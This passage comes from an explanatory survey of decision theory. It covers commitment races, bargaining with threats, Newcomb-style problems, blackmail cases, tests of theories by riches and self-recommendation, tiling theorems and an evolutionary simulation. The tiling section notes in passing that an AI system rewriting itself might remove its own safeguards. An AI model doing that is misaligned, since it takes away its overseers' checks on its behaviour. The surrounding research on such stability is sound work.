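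Two agents who do this may still demand too much between them, so each also commits to a limited punishment. Suppose they are dividing a pie, and both demand 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which she herself falls short of 51%. Each punishment causes a further shortfall, which brings a smaller punishment, until both are left with 47%. If both demand *d*% and *d* is between 50 and 66.7, each ends up with a share *x* such that

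$$x = (100 - d) - \tfrac{1}{2}(d - x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = 200 - 3d.$$

Demands of 55% leave each agent with 35%, and demands of 60% leave each with 20%. The punishment for falling short is necessary because otherwise an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get all 70% from someone who demanded 30%, and still keep 49% against someone who demanded 51%.

The proposal therefore works well only if the agents' demands nearly match. Its author expected superintelligences to guess each other's demands accurately. But if Row demands 66.7 acres and Column demands 50, the same punishments leave Row with 33.3 and Column with 16.7, so they waste half the land, compared with a quarter under Yudkowsky's method.

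On 13 April 2025, the author added a note giving the solution only a 75% chance of working, because an agent deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be swayed by its threats. Three days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" involving "rocks with ultimatums", agents so rigid that nobody can negotiate with them.

Suppose Alice plans to resist every unfair demand, except from a rock that became a rock before realising that she would make this exception. In Chicken, yielding to such a rock gets her 2 instead of 0. The exception also does not seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes every agent that it influenced. But if other agents reason as she does, those who become rocks without thinking about the consequences will get what they demand, so agents would benefit from committing early and in ignorance after all.

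A reader replied that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If unfair agents often turn themselves into rocks and hide their origins, others will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse their demands. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but became less certain that they would. The explanation requires Alice's refusal to affect the choices of agents who may be too simple to simulate her. The author suggested this might be possible if her decision comes partly from simpler reasoning that they can imagine. The author still thinks the limited punishments could stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

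### Whether updateless agents would race

A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argued that updateless agents should never end up in commitment races. Agents race because they might respond badly to learning what others have committed to, whereas an updateless agent responds to everything she learns as she would have wanted beforehand. If she sees that Bob has committed, she does not have to swerve, and can drive straight often enough to make him wish he had cooperated. Soto replied that she must still decide in advance which information her acts will depend on, and can get this wrong.

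An example supports Soto. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob is stubborn with probability *r*, meaning that he has locked his wheel whatever her policy is. If he is not stubborn, he predicts her policy and makes his best reply to it. The table gives the value of three policies by her prior.

| Alice's policy | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
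| Wait, but drive straight just over 1/4 of the time if he has committed | 2.55 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Wait, and swerve if he has committed | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The policy that the reader recommends is best only when *r* is between 0.4 and 2/3. When *r* is 0.3, Alice should always drive straight. If Bob has the same prior about her and reasons in the same way, they crash and get 0, although each expected 2.8. Both followed the policy that was best beforehand, and neither was afraid of information. Their mistake was in the prior, which left out an opponent who is neither stubborn nor responsive but has reasoned as they did.

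If Alice followed functional decision theory and knew that Bob was running exactly the same procedure, she would consider their choices together. She would see that driving straight leads to a crash, so both would wait and get 3. But the agents in a race may have quite different procedures, and they have to choose before finding out how similar they are.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A superintelligence would easily beat a human at the board game Go but would struggle to beat a copy of itself. He thinks coordination is like playing the copy, because more intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. Cooperation might still improve faster, but that is a further assumption.

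Wei Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009. He is less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution, even in theory, and does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's response to one game into a general decision theory. He finds it just as plausible that agents will all try to win the races as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

Kokotajlo later suggested that perhaps no simple algorithm in the family of CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory does well when many different agents interact over a long time, learn about each other and modify themselves. The best such algorithm might do worse than the top 10% of people, or even the top 90%. He has no proof of this and hopes it is false, but he thinks researchers should also consider less traditional algorithms, such as an idealised wise person with plenty of tools and a safe place to think.

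He also suggested that an agent could keep learning but wait until it had a better theory of bargaining before thinking in detail about what exploitative agents might do. This is more cautious than fixing a demand at once, but the agent still has to decide early what to ignore. If Bob can foresee that Alice will eventually think about him and give way, he can lock his wheel while she waits.

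## How to test a theory of correct decisions

Kokotajlo fears that the best simple algorithm might do worse than most people do. This fear assumes that decision theories can be scored. Writers on the subject have used several tests, which favour different theories. They have compared how rich a theory's followers become, asked whether those followers would keep the theory, run simulations, and checked the theory's advice against their own judgements about cases.

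### The argument from riches

In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT usually leave with $1,000,000 and followers of CDT with $1,000. Meacham thinks that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, we have at least a provisional reason to prefer the first theory. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper put the challenge to CDT as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

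Defenders of two-boxing have answered that if a good predictor pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham grants that this is consistent, but it will not persuade a follower of EDT, who thinks that an act which reliably goes with a large reward is the rational act. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so she is not looking for irrationality. Greene thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up poorer here.

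Another way to answer the challenge is to find cases in which EDT makes people poorer. Frank Arntzenius devised one about baseball. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, whose announcement has no effect on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will win, winning $2 is better than winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over the series, the follower of CDT expects to gain $7 and the follower of EDT expects to lose $7.

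Which theory makes people richer depends on the problems they face and the stakes. In one round of Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT on average. If the baseball bets were in units of $100,000, a single series would put CDT ahead by $1.4 million. Meacham concludes that riches give no reason to prefer EDT to CDT unless one accepts the Binding Principle, which would excuse EDT's losses at baseball. Someone who rejects the principle can either ignore riches or be unhappy with both theories.

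### Testing theories like medicines

Greene judges a decision theory partly by how rich its followers become, and looks for one that does better than either causal or evidential decision theory. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a drug. The experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing does not affect, and measures the result. In his view, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about what to vary.

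| What the experimenter varies | What she holds fixed | Best with an opaque box | Best with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act does not cause | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Whatever the act is not evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The decision theory | Whatever the theory does not cause | Take one | Take one |

The first row gives CDT's advice and the second gives EDT's. In the third row, the experiment starts when the agent could adopt a theory. This is before the prediction, so adopting a theory that recommends one-boxing usually gets the agent the million.

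Greene prefers to vary the theory because he finds it odd to count rationality as a handicap like weakness, false beliefs or bad luck, which can all stop people getting what they want. In his view, if two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the one who tends to do better should be the more rational.

To make the experiment well defined, he stipulates that the agent's credences match the real chances and that she can think without limit. The stipulation about credences matters because Nozick's original agent only had enormous confidence in the predictor, and we can't infer what one-boxers earn from her confidence.

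The method also gives the popular answer in the smoking lesion problem, which is to smoke. Neither the agent's act nor her theory causes the lesion, so if she follows a theory that recommends abstaining, she gives up the pleasure of smoking without protecting herself from cancer. Greene thinks this is a better reason to smoke than the intuition that smoking is right.

None of the older theories Greene examines passes completely. McClennen's resolute agent takes one box only if she hears about the prediction early enough to make a resolution, and in the usual story she doesn't. Meacham's cohesive theory gives the right answer in the smoking case only in its causal version, but that version's advice about Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's initial probability that the prediction has not happened yet. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy if that probability is above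 0.001. Greene asks what probability an agent with no evidence should give to the time being earlier than noon on 1 July 2017, and he sees no good way to answer.

Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty, since it does not refer to causes or dates. But his test does not support FDT in every case where it recommends one-boxing. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, FDT still recommends one-boxing, but no theory the agent adopts can have caused the forecast. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would measure the success of whatever produced the agent, so he does not count it. He also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

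### Faring well in a situation and faring well on average

Schwarz's main objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that "doing better" has more than one meaning. Suppose an agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows she will never be in such a position again. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats.

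Suppose ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, one in a million of those who would refuse. On average, refusers lose 10 cents and payers lose $1. Among people who have received a threat, refusers lose $100,000 and payers lose $1.

Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this measure. He admits that he cannot prove this is the right measure. The measure is also almost certain to favour CDT because, like CDT, it holds fixed how the situation arose.

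One reader replied that with a perfect predictor, a refuser would never receive a threat, so there would be no losses to compare. Schwarz answered that his predictors can make mistakes. The reader had anticipated this and pointed out that refusers would then lose less often than they gain. That is true, but it again relies on the average over everyone, which Schwarz does not accept as the standard.

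Schwarz does see a use for that average in engineering. Someone who wanted to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility would have to consider which problems the agent was likely to meet. But the best design would depend on the environment, and the engineer could also change what the agent wants. Suppose a follower of CDT plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin and cares about the twin's payoff as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to her and defecting 3 + 0 = 3. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. She therefore cooperates whatever she expects the twin to do. Similarly, a sufficiently proud follower of CDT would refuse to pay a blackmailer. For a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem practically never arises, Schwarz would build a follower of CDT who cares about other people.

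### Fair problems

Any theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers, so defenders of the argument from riches try to count only fair problems. Greene calls a problem fair if its rewards do not essentially refer to the theory an agent uses. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills its followers, just as we would learn nothing about whether a treatment cures flu by poisoning everyone who took it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects the agent to make.

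Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness differently, requiring that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on her "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every such problem. Schwarz objects that this is true only if "depend" is given a sense designed for FDT. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what the agent can affect now, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because her winnings also depend on the contents of a box that she cannot change.

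This objection applies less to Greene's definition, since it excludes only rewards tied to the theory itself. But the definition seems to allow *Procreation*, a case Schwarz uses against FDT. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life at 20 and never existing at 0. Suppose also that with probability 0.9 his father's choice depended on the same procedure as his own. Under FDT, refraining is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, because he would probably never have been born. Having the child is worth 20, so he has it. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and gets 100.

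A reader objected that if every father in the line had been in this position, the line could never have begun, because the first man would have had no reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he meant the dependence to be only probable, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT does better here. Greene's own test supports Schwarz, since no theory the son adopts can cause his father to have had him.

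### Would its followers keep the theory?

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so we can ask which choice each theory recommends. Meacham makes this precise by having each theory rank comprehensive strategies from best to worst, given some credences and utilities. A theory is *self-recommending* if the strategies that describe how its followers behave are among those it ranks best.

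An agent can want to bind herself even when her theory has no fault. She may know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget before she can bet on it. She may expect to care about different things later, as Strotz's consumer does, or to give in to temptation. Meacham sets these cases aside by considering only agents who expect to update properly, keep their utilities and follow the theory.

A binding act can also give other people information they could not otherwise get. Suppose the driver in the desert cannot read faces and guesses right only half the time. A hitchhiker who follows FDT would then not pay, since being willing to pay would not improve her chance of a lift. If she could instruct her bank to pay the driver, and the driver could read the instruction, her expected value would rise from $500,000 to $999,000. She would pay a great deal for the chance to give that instruction,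 but she has no reason to give up FDT, because the driver would not notice a change of theory.

EDT fails the self-recommendation test when both boxes are transparent, because it ranks the strategy of leaving the $1,000 above what its followers do. CDT fails in Satan's Apple, where it ranks taking the first 100 pieces far above accepting them all. Both theories pass in these cases if the agent has binding acts, because she can then choose the best strategy directly. The cohesive theory passes almost by construction, since it requires the agent to follow the strategy it ranks highest.

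Passing the test therefore proves little by itself. A theory that told people to follow the policy with the lowest expected utility under their prior would also recommend itself. Failing the test is more worrying, but some philosophers would not mind. Brian Hedden has defended time-slice rationality, the view that each momentary self is a separate decision-maker. Jesse Clifton and a co-author explain that, on this view, the later self has no duty to avoid a loss that the earlier self foresaw, although the earlier self should bind the later one if she can.

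### Tiling theorems

Reflective stability raises the more practical question of whether a follower of a theory would rewrite herself if she could. A follower of CDT would, if she had the chance before the predictor examined her. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which followers of Wei Dai's UDT would not rewrite themselves. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They study this partly because an AI system might otherwise remove its own safeguards. They describe their results as "mathematical sketches".

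In their model, some acts are self-modifying, meaning that they force the agent to respond in a certain way to certain observations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. For any policy π, they define an effective policy, eff(π), which behaves the same way outwardly but contains no self-modification. They then assume *policy fairness*:

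$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } E[u \mid \pi_1] = E[u \mid \pi_2].$$

In other words, the agent expects her rewards to depend on her outward behaviour and not on how she produces it. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same.

The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. For any self-modifying policy, there is an effective policy that has the same expected utility without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. For the hitchhiker, rewiring herself to pay and then paying has the same expected utility as just paying.

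Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Realistic agents have to think again when new situations arise. A useful theorem should therefore allow the earlier self to trust the later one without knowing exactly what she will do. This requirement is called the *Vingean principle*.

An earlier version of the theory, UDT 1.0, comes closer to this because it chooses the response to each observation separately. But these separate choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If she thinks her other choice is red with probability *r*, pressing red is worth 5*r* and pressing green is worth 10(1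 − *r*). She presses red if *r* is above 2/3, although pressing green twice would have earned her more.

An agent who might fall into this trap has a reason to turn herself into a follower of UDT 1.1. The second theorem excludes such traps by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act it prescribes also looks at least as good to her. Given this assumption and policy fairness, a follower of UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues call the extra assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that her own decisions are good.

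Their third theorem comes closest to what they want. The agent knows that she will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not which acts it will recommend. The theorem requires several other assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to just one other observation and cannot set off further modifications.
- Modifying herself is worth the same to her as pretending to, given that she will perform the later act anyway.
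- She is certain that the later act she chooses separately will also be the best one in combination with her present act.
- She expects the later choice to achieve at least the value of the best combination, even though she does not know what the choice will be.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They regard this assumption, and the agent's ability to reason about her own probabilities, as weaknesses that a theory of limited computation should fix. They have conjectures about how to do this but no theorem. Their results show that, under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to change how she chooses her policy, but not that the policy is good.

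### The evolutionary simulation

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests the argument from riches in a simulation. Agents play a game many times, and those with higher scores are more likely to reproduce. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies and 0.1% changes type at random.

The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population of 10,000 is split equally between agents who always defect, agents who always cooperate and followers of FDT. The defectors stand in for followers of CDT. Each player sees a signal that correctly identifies the other's type 90% of the time. Followers of FDT cooperate if the signal indicates another follower of FDT, and otherwise defect.

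| Type | Expected score in the first generation |
|---|---|
| Follows FDT | 6.8 |
| Always defects | 6.1 |
| Always cooperates | 3.1 |

Followers of FDT came to dominate once the signal was about 65% accurate. At 60% or below they always defected, so they spread no faster than the defectors. When defectors started with a large majority, followers of FDT still took over, but only because random changes of type kept adding to their numbers. Without those changes, defectors continued to outnumber them by around nine to one.

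The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a 99% accurate predictor. A follower of FDT expects 9,910 and a follower of CDT 1,100, so FDT spread quickly even in a population that began with no FDT followers. With random prizes and random accuracy above 50%, FDT soon dominated in three of six runs, all with a predictor at least 68.9% accurate. When one-boxing would not earn more, followers of FDT take both boxes and earn the same as everyone else.

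In the third game, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two thirds of the average guess. Some agents guess at random. Followers of FDT assume that all other followers of FDT will guess the same as they do, while followers of CDT leave other followers of CDT out of their calculations. In an evenly divided population, followers of FDT guess 21.05, which is exactly right on average, and followers of CDT guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

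These results depend on which agents took part. The simulation left out EDT because it was considered unpopular, although followers of EDT would also treat their own choice as a guide to what similar agents will do. It also included no followers of CDT who cared about others, like the ones Schwarz would build. In the third game, the followers of CDT did worse because they ignored each other, and the paper itself calls their behaviour rather shallow.

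FDT followers had a flaw too. They responded to the signal even when everyone in the population followed FDT, so they sometimes defected against each other by mistake. Their average score in such a population was 6.7, but it would have been 7 if they had ignored the signal.

The simulation also cannot distinguish following a theory from acting on instinct. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents who instinctively cooperated with their own kind, and recognised each other equally well, would have scored exactly the same as the followers of FDT. The results are good evidence that this behaviour spreads when agents can partly read each other, but they give no reason to accept average success as the measure of rationality, which Schwarz rejects.

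### Judgements about cases

Many people judge a theory by whether its advice seems right. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay $1 to escape ruin, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Such judgements may also depend on how the story is told. In a version by James Joyce, adapted from Jordan Howard Sobel, a psychologist offers the agent a $1,000 bill on Monday. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into her bank account if he predicted she would refuse the bill. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but it is more obvious that refusing the bill cannot change her bank balance. Sobel thought the usual story confuses people in ways that make one-boxing more attractive.

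Schwarz points out that CDT also has more general support from representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences, such as that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* should prefer *A* to *C*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem for CDT is easy to adapt to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent when she supposes that she performs an act. If she supposes that a fixed procedure returns something it does not, while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, her probabilities no longer seem coherent.

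### Why winning cannot settle the matter

Clifton and his co-author argue that choosing whichever theory "wins" cannot settle any of these disputes. They consider four things that winning might mean.

Deciding correctly might mean avoiding any plan that is certain to turn out worse than some alternative. The standard arguments show that an agent who does this behaves as if she had some prior, but not which one. Agents who pay in counterfactual mugging and agents who refuse can therefore both pass this test, since each policy is best under some prior.

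Winning might instead mean doing as well as possible in the long run. Results about long-run performance assume that the agent can keep trying different strategies and observe how well they work. This assumption fails for the hitchhiker and for anyone else whose first mistake is permanent.

A third possibility is to use whatever has worked before. Past success is a good guide only if the same causes are still at work, and one needs a reason to believe that they are. If that reason is just more past success, it needs justification too. In the simulation, for example, FDT won in three games, but this is little evidence about a fourth until someone explains what the games have in common.

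Finally, winning might mean recommending what already seems right. Clifton and his co-author reply that if we should judge acts by their consequences, a match with our intuitions is not in itself a reason to accept a theory. They conclude that we also need principles that are not about performance, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. They think we can reflect on which of these principles are most compelling, as we do in ethics.

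Their argument does not refute Greene, who gives a reason of this kind when he says that rationality should not be a handicap. But it does show that his case depends on that reason. His experiments can measure the effects of varying the act or the theory, but no experiment can show which one to vary.

The table shows how each theory does on each test. "Best act" means the act that leaves the agent with the most once her situation is fixed, and "riches" compares average winnings in the two versions of Newcomb's problem.

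| Theory | Best act | Riches | Self-recommendation | Simulation | A judgement it offends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Passes | Poor in both | Fails without binding acts | Lost two games, kept 22% in the third | The hitchhiker should pay |
| EDT | Fails | Rich only with an opaque box | Fails without binding acts | Not entered | Harmless smoking is fine |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | Fails | Depends on the prior | Passes by construction | Not entered | An alcoholic should avoid the bar |
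| UDT 1.1 | Fails | Rich in both | Passes if the world is fair | Not entered | Nobody should pay for a lost coin toss |
| FDT | Fails | Rich in both | Not covered by the tiling theorems | Won two games, reached 78% in the third | Nobody should choose the box with the bomb |

Two people could agree on every entry and still disagree about which theory is correct. Someone who thinks a correct decision is the best act in a fixed situation will choose CDT and regard its followers' lower payoffs as bad luck. Someone who judges a theory by how well its followers do will choose UDT or FDT, based on the second column. More simulations would not resolve the disagreement, because both people already agree about who gets the money.

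Other entries could still change. A proof that FDT tiles, or a demonstration that UDT stops tiling once its followers have limited computing time, would matter to anyone who cares about stability. A clear account of the impossible suppositions FDT requires could also change its row.
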